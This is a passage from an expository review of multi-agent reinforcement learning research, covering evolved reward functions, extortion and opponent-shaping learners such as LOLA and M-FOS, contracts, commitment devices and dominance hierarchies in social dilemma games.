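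The study gives some support to Hendrycks's claim that competition between individuals does not by itself produce concern for others, but less to his claim that competition produces hostility. Agents with individual networks and random partners did no worse than agents with no reward network, and in Harvest they did somewhat better, although they fined each other more than agents with shared networks did.

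The size of the population may have limited the advantage of spite. A fine costs the attacker 1 point and its target 50. If selection compares an agent's income with the average of the other 49 agents, the attacker's relative position improves by 50/49 − 1, or almost zero. In a population of ten, it would improve by 50/9 − 1, or about 4.6 points. Training fewer agents in the same game could therefore favour reward functions that make harming others attractive.

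### A planner that wants the group to do well

A planner that controlled all five agents to maximize group income would, in Cleanup, send just enough of them to clean and let the rest collect apples. Its choices would not depend on which agents cleaned or how unequal their incomes were. In Harvest, it would leave enough apples in each patch for regrowth until the final steps, then strip every patch, since apples that grow after step 1,000 have no value. It would not issue fines in either game, because each fine lowers the group's income by 51.

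Hughes and colleagues warn that giving learners the group's income as their reward leads to lazy agents. Each of the five agents gets the same reward whether it worked or not, so it struggles to learn which of its own actions helped, and the problem grows with the number of agents. Hughes and colleagues exaggerate somewhat when they call the method ineffective, since Guo and colleagues' agents did better with a common reward than with individual ones.

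With shared networks, selection was based on group income, but no agent had group income as its reward. The agents' reward may have been close to group income in Cleanup, where they were rewarded for their own apples and for other players' apples. It was further from group income in Harvest. If the evolved reward did fall when incomes were high, agents received less reward for outcomes that increased group income. This can still raise group income, because short-sighted learners do not account for fast harvesting leaving fewer apples later, and the evolved penalty discourages them from harvesting too fast. A planner that already accounted for this would not need the penalty. If it pursued the evolved reward, it might hold back even where the apples could withstand more harvesting.

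Changing the rules of Harvest so that apples return on a timer would distinguish these cases. A planner for the group would harvest at full speed as soon as it knew about the change. Agents with the evolved reward might keep holding back even after learning the new rules, because their reward would still favour restraint. Only further selection on the reward networks would remove that restraint. A disposition produced by an evolved reward can therefore be more durable than a learned habit, since additional training reinforces it.

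### Rewards that evolved for winning

The same method can train agents to compete. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and is sent back to its base.

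Agents whose only reward was the result of the game learned nothing, because a single signal after 4,500 actions gives little indication of which actions mattered. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own table of rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Agents learned to increase the discounted total of these rewards, but selection depended only on winning. The program regularly compared two agents by estimating the probability that a team of two copies of one would beat a team of two copies of the other. If the gap was large enough, the program replaced the weaker agent, including its reward table, with an altered copy of the stronger one.

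These clone teams existed only in the calculation. In training, agents played with teammates of similar skill from the whole population. A team's strength was calculated as the sum of its members' ratings, so an agent's fitness was its contribution to whatever team it was on. Teammates win and lose together, so helping a teammate is not a sacrifice, and the reward tables did not have to solve a social dilemma. Wang and colleagues contrast this with their own work. In Capture the Flag, the evolved reward gives agents more frequent feedback on the way to a goal that teammates share, while in Cleanup and Harvest it also has to overcome a conflict between the individual and the group.

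Early in training, the agents' tables gave a high reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled. The agents learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. In the middle of training they followed their teammates around, but they mostly stopped doing this later, and towards the end they defended their own base more.

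Selection for winning against others thus increased the reward for attacking them. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of effect from selection by relative performance. This increase is weak evidence for a hostile disposition, though, because tagging helps win the game, so a planner that wanted to win would also tag. None of the comparison agents was a neutral control, so chance copying among 30 agents may account for some of the shift. The same training also produced good teammates. According to the review article *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey found the agents more collaborative than the human participants.

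An agent that is rewarded for each tag should behave differently from a planner that tags only to win, once tagging stops helping. Suppose a new rule let tagged opponents return at once, still carrying the flag. The planner would stop tagging unless tagging had some other use. The rewarded agent would continue, and further learning would not stop it while its reward function still rewarded tags.

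A test with human players did show the agents departing from planning, but for another reason. Two professional games testers played a fixed pair of agents on a single map. After six hours of practice, they won consistently by learning the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. A planner whose goal was to win would have changed its routes after a few defeats. The agents did not, because their weights were fixed and they could only follow their trained policy.

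### Populations whose moral rewards are fixed

Researchers can also fix the rewards by hand and see how agents with different goals fare against each other. This shows which goals selection would favour if it acted on income, without running any selection. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) did this in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, with populations of 16 Q-learners that play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Selfish agents learn from the game's payoffs. Four pro-social types are instead rewarded for a high joint payoff, equal payoffs, cooperating, or following a norm against defecting on a partner that cooperated in its previous move. Four anti-social types have roughly the opposite rewards. Each population contains eight agents of one type and one of each other type. In every episode, each agent sees what the others did last,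 chooses a partner and plays one round.

After 30,000 episodes, about 70% of agents cooperated in populations where most agents valued the joint payoff or cooperation itself. But pro-social agents generally earned less in the game than selfish and anti-social ones. If Tennant and colleagues had copied agents in proportion to their game payoffs, pro-social reward functions would probably have become less common, at least from these starting mixtures.

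This looks inconsistent with the models of partner choice, in which cooperative agents pair up with each other and leave the others out. The results may differ because a new pair forms in those models only if both agents prefer it. In Tennant and colleagues' game, the chosen agent has to play, so an exploiter can keep picking cooperators.

The norm-following agents did worst, partly because of the partners they chose. They lost 5 points of reward for defecting on a partner whose last move was to cooperate, and got nothing otherwise. All the agents acted at random 5% of the time, so a norm-follower sometimes broke the norm by accident with a cooperative partner, but could not break it with one that always defected. The norm-followers therefore learned to seek out aggressive partners and cooperated with them despite being exploited. A planner with the same reward and the same occasional errors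 would do the same. The agents optimised their reward correctly, but the reward did not express the reciprocity it was meant to encourage.

Selfish agents mostly learned to defect. They cooperated most often, close to 40% of the time, in populations where the majority valued equality. So the majority's rewards can change how a selfish agent behaves even when its own reward stays the same.

More recently, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, proposed setting the reward by hand to match what selection among relatives would favour. Each agent has a string of artificial genes, and its reward is its own payoff plus h times its partner's payoff, where h is the share of genes the two have in common. In one experiment, 64 short-sighted Q-learners, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes, learned separately how to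 treat each partner. They came to cooperate with partners for whom h exceeded c/b, the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the partner. Without the partner's payoff in the reward, they all defected.

Waibel and colleagues' robots reached the same threshold by selection, without any reward that included concern for relatives. The agents in Rosseau and colleagues' experiments do not reproduce, and a one-shot maximiser with the same reward would also cooperate above the threshold. The results therefore confirm that the reward works as intended, but not that selection would produce it. Rosseau and colleagues leave evolving populations to future work.

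The reward allows relationships that do not divide agents into teams. Take agents with the genes 000000, 110000 and 001100, and suppose an agent that cooperates loses half as much as its partner gains. The agent with 000000 shares four of six genes with each of the others, so it and each of them cooperate with one another. The other two share only two genes, so they defect against each other.

Selection on individual payoff can also change how agents learn without changing their rewards. In Mintz and Fu (2024), *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, Q-learners choose whether to contribute to a common fund, and selection acts on how much they explore. Depending on how the fund pays out, selection favours more exploration, less exploration, or an intermediate amount.

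Mintz and Fu also ran their learners without selection, in a game where each contribution cost 1 and returned 0.9 to each of the five players, including the contributor. An agent maximising its one-shot payoff would contribute nothing, since each contribution loses it 0.1. With a high learning rate and little weight on the future, the learners contributed about 85% of the time. Mintz and Fu argue that this small loss is hard for an agent to detect because its payoff depends mostly on what the other four do. Agents can thus cooperate without being rewarded for helping others or selected for cooperation, because they have not learned that defecting earns more.

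## Training against partners that adapt

A naive learner adjusts its behavior only to raise its own payoff, so a partner can exploit it by ensuring that the learner earns more when it cooperates more, while the partner keeps most of the gains. Researchers have trained agents that do this and found that two agents trying to exploit each other's learning can end up cooperating.

### The extortion relation

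In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix the relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Let s be the player's own average payoff and s′ its partner's. An extortion strategy enforces

s − P = χ (s′ − P),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. Both players gain over mutual defection together or not at all, but the extortioner always gains χ times as much.

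With the payoffs from the first section (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), a strategy can enforce a factor of 3 by cooperating 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and always defecting after its partner defects.

| Previous round | Chance of cooperating now | Change in cooperation | (own payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.6 | −0.4 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | −1 | −10 |
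| Only the partner cooperated | 0.6 | +0.6 | +6 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change in cooperation is the extortioner's chance of cooperating now, minus 1 if it cooperated in the previous round. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. Each number in the last column is ten times the change in its row, so those numbers must also average zero, which is the extortion relation with a factor of 3. The partner's strategy affects how often each row occurs but not this result.

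A partner that cooperates in a share c of the rounds earns 1 + 0.8c, and the extortioner earns 1 + 2.4c. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner defects in 40% of rounds and earns 3.4, while the partner earns 1.8. The partner would earn only 1 by always defecting, so a naive learner that keeps increasing its own payoff will learn to cooperate fully. Two extortioners earn only 1 each, because each one's gain has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if neither gains anything.

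The committing maximiser in the first section, which returned cooperation 40% of the time, used a factor of 13. As the factor grows, the extortioner's payoff approaches 3.67 and its partner's approaches 1.

A far-sighted partner should accept these terms from a fixed strategy, but if the extortioner is also learning, the partner may do better by refusing to cooperate until the terms improve. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments in which people played against extortionate and generous computer programs. When the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may have seen no point in holding out against a program.

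Extortion does less well under selection. Suppose one unconditional cooperator joins a population that uses the strategy above. It earns 1.8 in every match, while each extortioner earns 3.4 against the cooperator and 1 against every other extortioner. In a population of more than four, the cooperator has the higher average payoff. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) modelled this kind of competition in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* and found that extortion is only temporary in large populations. It can spread by chance among unconditional defectors, since both types earn P there, and more cooperative strategies can then invade. When Hilbe and colleagues excluded strategies close to extortion, average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations hardly ever reached cooperation.

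### Learning to shape a partner's learning

The strategies in that model were fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed a learner, known as LOLA, that takes its partner's learning into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase

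V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the next step that a naive partner would take and η is the size of that step. This adds a term to the agent's update that is proportional to

(∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first factor measures how much the agent gains when its partner's policy changes, and the second measures how the agent's policy alters the direction in which the partner learns. Together they push the agent towards behaviour that teaches its partner to act in the agent's favour.

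Foerster and colleagues compared naive learners with LOLA agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for defecting alone and −3 for cooperating alone. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, close to constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and their play was consistent with Tit for Tat 81% of the time.

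An agent that anticipated its partner's update as a LOLA agent's rather than a naive learner's gained nothing. It averaged −1.17 against a LOLA agent, while a second LOLA agent averaged −1.04. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that LOLA would not lead to an arms race of ever deeper anticipation, but they left open whether another kind of method could exploit it.

LOLA also computes each agent's update on the assumption that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape its partner without adapting to being shaped.

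Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, avoided this assumption by treating the partner's whole course of learning as one long game. Their agent, M-FOS, chooses a policy and plays a full repeated game with it. M-FOS then sees both players' policies and chooses again, while its partner updates by its own rule. After 100 of these games, training adjusts how M-FOS chooses policies to increase its total payoff across all of them. M-FOS doesn't need to know how its partner learns. The average payoffs per round in the same prisoner's dilemma that LOLA played were as follows.

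| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

A naive learner earns more against LOLA than against another naive learner, but against M-FOS it earns less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. No extortion strategy can do that to a partner that responds well. M-FOS did this by playing Tit for Tat until the learner had become cooperative, then switching back and forth between something like extortion and plain defection. The learner corrected its policy too slowly to keep up.

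M-FOS learned true extortion against a different partner, which was given M-FOS's next policy and played a best response to it. The two players' payoffs then lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as extortion requires, and M-FOS averaged −0.71. An agent that committed to a policy to maximise its own payoff could get at most −0.5 from such a partner.

The two results correspond to two of the planners in the first section. A partner that sees a policy before responding puts M-FOS in the position of a committing maximiser, and M-FOS comes close to that planner's solution. A naive learner reacts only afterwards, so a far-sighted maximiser has no reason to keep to any bargain once the learner is cooperating. M-FOS likewise defected at that point. Its exploitation therefore follows from counting payoffs over a long enough period when the partner does not, and requires no special preference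 for dominating others.

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with reward learning and with a genetic algorithm, which relies on selection, and reported the better result for each partner. Both versions exploited the naive learner, earning −0.51 with reward learning and −0.75 with selection. Only the genetic algorithm version exploited LOLA, while the reward-learning version settled close to mutual cooperation with it. Since both versions had the same goal, selection may have searched more widely in that case.

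Lu and colleagues first trained each M-FOS agent only with naive learners, which it learned to exploit. They then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents. As the agents trained with each other, they learned to cooperate and mostly arrived at Tit for Tat.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

LOLA needs a model of how its partner learns, and M-FOS needs to observe its partner learning over many games. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used neither in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory of the current game from round to round. They play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which each agent receives a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone.

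In training, an agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a partner with a fixed strategy made up of five random probabilities, like the policies in the LOLA experiments. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has and must infer this from their play. Across ten random seeds, agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, although each was rewarded only for its own payoff and no agent was copied.

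Weis and colleagues explain this as a chain of three steps, and they tested each step separately.

1. Adapting within a game. An agent that trained only against the random fixed strategies learned to identify its partner during the game and switch to a best response. Its weights stay the same while it plays, so the adaptation takes place in its memory. This is called in-context learning.
2. Being extorted. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, getting the larger share of the reward. An agent that adapts to whatever pays within a game can be led in the same way as a naive learner, only faster.
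3. Extorting each other. The researchers then trained two of these extortioners together. Cooperation increased during each game, and further training reinforced the increase.

The last step occurs because two extortioners earn only the payoff for mutual defection, and each can earn more by becoming a little more cooperative. In the example with a factor of 3, suppose one of them starts to cooperate 10% of the time after its partner defects. Its payoff rises from 1 to 1.11, and its partner's rises to 1.34. If both make this change, each earns 1.4. The incentive lasts as long as an agent gets back more than a third of any extra cooperation it offers, because cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 and each act of cooperation it receives raises it by 3.

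Two further experiments support the first link in the chain. In one, the agents were told at the start of each game whether their partner was another learner or a fixed strategy, and which strategy it was, so they had nothing to infer. In the other, they trained only with another learner. Both experiments ended in mutual defection.

The evidence for the later links is more mixed. Weis and colleagues used two kinds of agent, one that plans and one that doesn't. The planning extortioner earned only about 0.9 per round against its frozen victim, less than the 1 that each would have earned if both had cooperated. The non-planning extortioner earned about 1.25, but it played irregularly, and the researchers suspect it had found a complex trick that worked on that particular victim. When two non-planning extortioners trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they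 went back to defecting.

The agents also cooperated selectively. Partway through training, they began games with other learners by trying to extort them, and cooperation then increased. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate. A far-sighted maximiser would treat both kinds of partner much the same way.

### Does planning make a difference?

The planning agent learns a model that predicts upcoming actions, observations and rewards. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds in this model and makes actions with better simulated results more likely. The other agent is model-free, meaning it adjusts its behaviour directly from the rewards it receives. Both kinds of agent cooperated after training with the mixed partners and defected in the two comparison experiments, so the training conditions mattered more here than whether the agent planned.

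However, planning had only a weak effect on the agent's choices. With the settings Weis and colleagues used, if one action earns 10 points more than another over the simulated rounds, the odds of choosing it rise by only about 10%. The agent mostly does what the model predicts it would normally do, which the model has learned from earlier games. Simulation shifts that behaviour slightly in each of up to 30 training phases. The agent is therefore closer to a reward learner with some foresight than to a planner that works out a strategy from the rules.

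A planner that knew the game ended after round 100 would defect in that round, because cooperating could no longer gain it anything. If two such planners were certain of each other's reasoning, neither could reward cooperation in round 99, so both would defect then too, and likewise in every earlier round. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as a reasonable approximation of an endless game because their networks are small.

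Uncertainty about the partner can change this conclusion. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) cites a result by the economist David Kreps and colleagues for games of known length. If each player thinks the other might be playing Tit for Tat, even rational players will often cooperate, because defecting early would reveal that they aren't playing it themselves. In the mixed training, a partner could be a fixed strategy that reciprocates. Both comparison experiments removed that uncertainty, either by identifying the partner or by removing the fixed strategies. A rational planner might therefore cooperate and defect in the same places as the trained agents, without any mutual extortion. But few random strategies resemble Tit for Tat, so it isn't clear that the uncertainty was strong enough to sustain cooperation.

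Ending each game at a random point would help separate the two explanations. Two planners that knew each other's identity could then sustain cooperation, but on Weis and colleagues' account, agents that were told whom they faced should still defect, because they would not need to adapt during the game and so could not be shaped.

The result also depends on the game. The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate, so two agents that stop extorting each other have little left to disagree about. Chicken leaves more room for conflict. Lu and colleagues ran LOLA in a version where a player that goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 at the other's expense, and both lose 100 if neither swerves. Two LOLA agents averaged −86 each, because each went straight to try to teach the other to swerve. Pairs of M-FOS agents averaged about zero, so mutual shaping can avoid such heavy losses,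 but it doesn't reliably produce cooperation.

Shaping has worked in at least one richer game. In the coin game described earlier, an agent loses 2 points when its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate their partner's policy from its behaviour instead of reading it directly. M-FOS earned 44 points in this game while its naive partner lost 25. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models, which also adapt in context, could learn to cooperate through mutual extortion, but their experiments covered only small networks in the prisoner's dilemma.

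### Random and uncertain social preferences

Baker's own experiments make agents uncertain about each other's goals. At the start of each training game, the program randomly divides the agents into groups whose members share rewards to random degrees. An agent's reward may therefore depend heavily, slightly or not at all on its partner's. Each agent sees a noisy version of these relationships, with more noise for some agents than for others. An agent with little information has to judge from its partner's behaviour whether the two share rewards. For testing, Baker removed all reward sharing and all noise, so each agent received only its own reward and had accurate information about this.

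In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with R = 2, P = 0, S = −2 and T = 4, ordinary selfish learners ended up always defecting. Agents trained with random preferences cooperated with each other in the selfish test. They also defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so their cooperation was not just a habit left over from sharing rewards.

A far-sighted maximiser could behave the same way. Each training game had a 10% chance of ending after any round, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9. By the formula from the first section, cooperation is sustainable with these payoffs at any discount factor of 0.5 or higher. So the random preferences seem to have helped the learners find an equilibrium that was already available to selfish planners.

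Reciprocity depended on differences in what agents knew. When all agents saw the same noisy information, they went back to constant defection. When they had the same level of uncertainty but saw different noise, they cooperated but often let a constant defector exploit them. Reciprocity also depended on playing 10% of the time against earlier versions of the agents, which presumably kept behaviour in training more varied. As in Weis and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to respond to their partners when they met varied behaviour and could not know in advance what to expect.

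Baker also tested whether agents would judge a partner by how it had treated others. Three agents took turns, with two playing while the third watched. After training with random preferences, an agent that had only watched was much more likely to defect against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. In a harder test, agents had to remember a cooperative partner over several rounds and tell it apart from a defector, and they did so only imperfectly.

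With more than two agents, reciprocity can also produce exclusion. In a simulated physical world called Oasis, three agents have to eat to survive, but there is only enough food for two. They can attack each other, and an agent that dies loses 100 points and returns after a delay. Selfish learners died often, with deaths spread fairly evenly among them. Agents trained with random preferences died less often and earned more, but in some training conditions a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game. The other two had formed an alliance and mostly kept it away from the food.

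All the reward sharing in this training was positive or zero, so no agent gained directly from another's loss. The alliance came from the shortage of food. A planner with the goal of surviving would also look for one ally and keep the third agent out. When Baker assigned two agents to a permanent team, they controlled the food more consistently and earned more than the agents that had to find their own allies.

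## Experiments that give learning agents a way to commit

Baker's agents could get a partner to cooperate only through how they played. In other experiments, agents can also bind themselves before they act, as a committing maximiser does. If an agent cooperates because the game will fine it for defecting, it is responding to a commitment device that the designer supplied. An agent has a disposition to keep its word if it cooperates because it promised to, even though it could gain by defecting and would not be punished. Similarly, it has a disposition to carry out threats if it retaliates after a threat has failed, even though this leaves it worse off.

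*A commitment account of norm externalisation* defines a commitment as a signal, sent before play, that raises the sender's relative payoff for carrying out some action and strengthens the receiver's expectation that the sender will do so. In Chicken, a driver who tears off the steering wheel can no longer swerve. Reputation can have a similar effect if the future agreements an agent would lose by breaking one today are worth more than what it would gain. A planner would follow through in both cases, so following through can be evidence of a disposition only where the commitment device is missing or too weak.

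### Contracts that change the rewards

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let one agent propose a contract before the game starts. The contract moves reward between agents according to what they do, and any agent can veto it. If none does, the program makes the transfers automatically, though agents can still choose any action.

Their example uses the same prisoner's dilemma used to test LOLA, in which each agent gets −2 if both defect. Under the contract, an agent that defects transfers 1.5 of reward to its partner.

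| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Defect | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the partner does, and both agents earn more reward by signing the contract than by refusing it. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that there is "no concept of 'breaking' a contract", because the transfers are part of the reward. An agent that maximises its reward in a single round would also cooperate in the changed game.

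They proved that if contracts can specify any transfer and a single agent proposes them, total reward is as high as possible in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing its policy at any point in the game. However, the proposer takes the entire gain from the contract. In the example, the partner gets −2 without a contract, so the proposer can require it to transfer 1 for signing, which leaves the proposer with 0 and the partner still with −2. With the payoffs from the first section, a committing maximiser would propose a contract that gives it 5 and its partner 1, whereas an extortion strategy can earn at most about 3.67.

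The prisoner's dilemma experiments did not allow contracts this unequal. Christoffersen and colleagues fixed the form of the contract for each game and let the agents choose a single number. In the prisoner's dilemma, that number was the fine for defecting, which applied to everyone equally. In Cleanup it was a payment for each piece of waste removed, and in Harvest it was a fine for taking apples where few remained.

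The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total reward at every group size. Agents trained separately did far worse, as did agents that could give each other reward but not sign contracts.

Of these experiments, the one in which gifts failed comes closest to testing for a disposition. Agents in the prisoner's dilemma could make gifts in an extra step after playing. An agent that reliably rewarded cooperation in that step would have given its partner a reason to cooperate, much as a contract does. But once the partner has moved, a gift only lowers the giver's reward, so a selfish learner has no reason to keep giving.

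In Cleanup and Harvest, a standard learning algorithm often failed with contracts, possibly because agents were choosing contracts before they had learned to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues developed a two-stage method called MOCA to address this. For the first nine tenths of training, MOCA imposes random contracts so that agents learn to play under each. It then freezes how they play and trains only how they propose and accept contracts. Agents trained with MOCA did at least as well in these games as a single controller trained to maximise the group's total reward, except in two-agent Harvest, where the agents had enough space to avoid interfering with each other. The controller is a weak standard, though, because the number of joint actions it must choose from grows exponentially with the number of agents.

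Contracts can also help when cooperation would leave some agents worse off without compensation. In a traffic game, an ambulance that loses 100 points per step is stuck behind slower cars that lose only 1. The cars gain nothing by letting it pass, but a contract allows the ambulance to transfer points to them in return.

### Binding plans without payments

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) leaves the rewards unchanged and lets agents bind their actions instead. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment carries out the proposed actions. Otherwise, every agent chooses freely. When learning what to propose, each agent considers how its proposals affect the others' willingness to commit.

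In the same prisoner's dilemma, agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it. When no agreement was in force, their probability of cooperating fell to zero, so training with the commitment device had not given them a general habit of cooperating. They would also commit to a plan in which they defected and their partner cooperated, but rejected the reverse, as would a reward maximiser that was able to commit.

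Some agreements required an agent to accept a loss. In one game, two agents get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, one gains 2 and the other loses 1, and each always does at least as well by choosing the action that can gain 2. No agreement about a single round benefits both, but taking turns gives each an average of 0.5 a round. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns. After gaining 2, an agent would do better to avoid its loss in the next round, but the environment carries out the plan anyway.

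Mutual defection remains an equilibrium with this device, because an agent gains nothing by proposing cooperation to a partner that proposes defection. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tested a version that, during training, penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement. With this penalty, groups of up to ten agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals in a game about contributing to a common fund, and most agents contributed.

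Zhu and colleagues also ran MOCA in the prisoner's dilemma, and its agents ended up defecting, the opposite of what Christoffersen and colleagues had found. Zhu and colleagues say that MOCA needs hand-crafted rules and a suitable choice of possible contracts. If so, much of the cooperation in the contract experiments depended on the designer knowing which behaviour to reward or fine.

### Costly agreements under selection

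*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) studied agreements in a population of 100 whose members tend to imitate those with higher payoffs, whereas neither of the experiments above copied successful agents. Members play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. A proposer pays ε to arrange an agreement and cooperates if its partner accepts. A partner that accepts and then defects must pay the proposer δ. If the partner declines, the two don't play.

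Proposers compete with unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, fake committers and free-riders. Fake committers accept agreements and then defect. Free-riders cooperate under an agreement but never pay to arrange one. When two proposers meet, each pays ε/2 on average.

In a large population, a proposer is more likely to take over from defectors, fake committers or free-riders than the reverse if

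ε < 2(b − c)/3 and δ > c + 3ε/4.

The first condition protects proposers from free-riders, and the second protects them from fake committers. With b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.2, compensation has to exceed 1.15. If fake committers paid compensation only half the time, it would have to exceed 2.3.

An agent that breaks an agreement with a cooperating partner saves c, so the second condition requires compensation larger than this saving. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, tested this with a wider range of strategies, including proposers that break their own agreements. With high compensation, the most successful strategy proposed agreements, honoured them and defected when there was none. With low compensation, various defectors could take over.

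In Han and colleagues' model, raising compensation beyond the threshold made little difference, but the cost of arranging agreements, ε, mattered a lot. If proposers could insist on sharing that cost, they could succeed with an ε of up to 2(b − c). Agreements also needed milder penalties than punishment without prior consent, which required a penalty of about 14 to produce as much cooperation at the same small cost. When ε was high, punishment worked better because it also affected free-riders.

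Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that proposers and free-riders can coexist. If a proposer pays only once its partner has agreed, the proposers' share of such a mixture is

1 − (ε/2)/(b − c − ε/2).

This share falls to one half at Han and colleagues' limit of 2(b − c)/3 and to zero at ε = b − c. A planner that knew its partner would cooperate only under an agreement would also stop proposing at ε = b − c, because the agreement would then bring no net gain. Selection and planning therefore give the same threshold for when an agreement is worth arranging.

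Free-riders help cooperation if proposers must give up ε before they know whether a partner will accept. A lone proposer among defectors then loses ε in every encounter, while free-riders lose nothing, so the number of free-riders can drift upwards by chance. Once they make up more than ε/(b − c) of the population, proposing brings a net gain. When Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues removed the free-riders, defectors took over.

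If the game repeats, agreements can also include a threat. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) found that players took revenge for a broken agreement by defecting in the remaining rounds. Players lose nothing by carrying out this threat if the partner defects too, because defecting is then the best reply. Apologies could repair agreements broken by mistake, but only if apologising reduced the player's payoff enough. In the 2017 study, when apologising reduced an agent's payoff by about as much as cooperating did, or less, agents that accepted agreements, defected and apologised took over.

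### Dominance among learning agents

In Chicken, an agent gains if others know that it won't back down. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) examines whether reward learning alone would lead some agents to yield to others. In each episode, the program randomly pairs six agents, and each pair plays one round of Chicken. Each agent sees only its partner's identity. If both yield, each gets 0. If only one yields, it loses 2 and its partner gains 5. If neither yields, each loses 10.

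Rachum and colleagues report that all 300 populations settled into a hierarchy, with one agent in each pair standing firm much more often than the other. The rankings were largely arbitrary, since the populations produced 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. Dominance weakened as the researchers made it harder for agents to identify their partners.

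This fits a convention based on learned predictions. Each agent makes the best choice given what it has learned to expect, and a one-shot maximiser with the same expectations would make the same choice. Which of the two agents yields seems to depend on chance events early in training.

Rachum and colleagues describe dominant agents as enforcing the hierarchy, because a subordinate that stands firm usually loses 10. But both agents move at the same time, so the dominant agent makes its usual move without seeing whether it is being challenged. With these payoffs, standing firm is its best choice if it expects its partner to yield more than 8/13 (about 62%) of the time. The study did not test whether dominant agents would keep standing firm below that figure, as an agent committed to a threat would. In preliminary runs with faster learning, agents changed rank, which suggests that dominance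 depends on expectations that further experience can change.

In a further experiment, Rachum and colleagues put trained agents into groups with untrained ones and trained only the newcomers. With two experienced agents present, the four newcomers typically reproduced 80% of the original dominance relationships among themselves, compared with 50% by chance. Newcomers that learned to yield to the experienced agents may have generalised this behaviour to other newcomers. Fixing the experienced agents' weights had in effect committed them, because they could not learn to back down.

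### Programs that read each other

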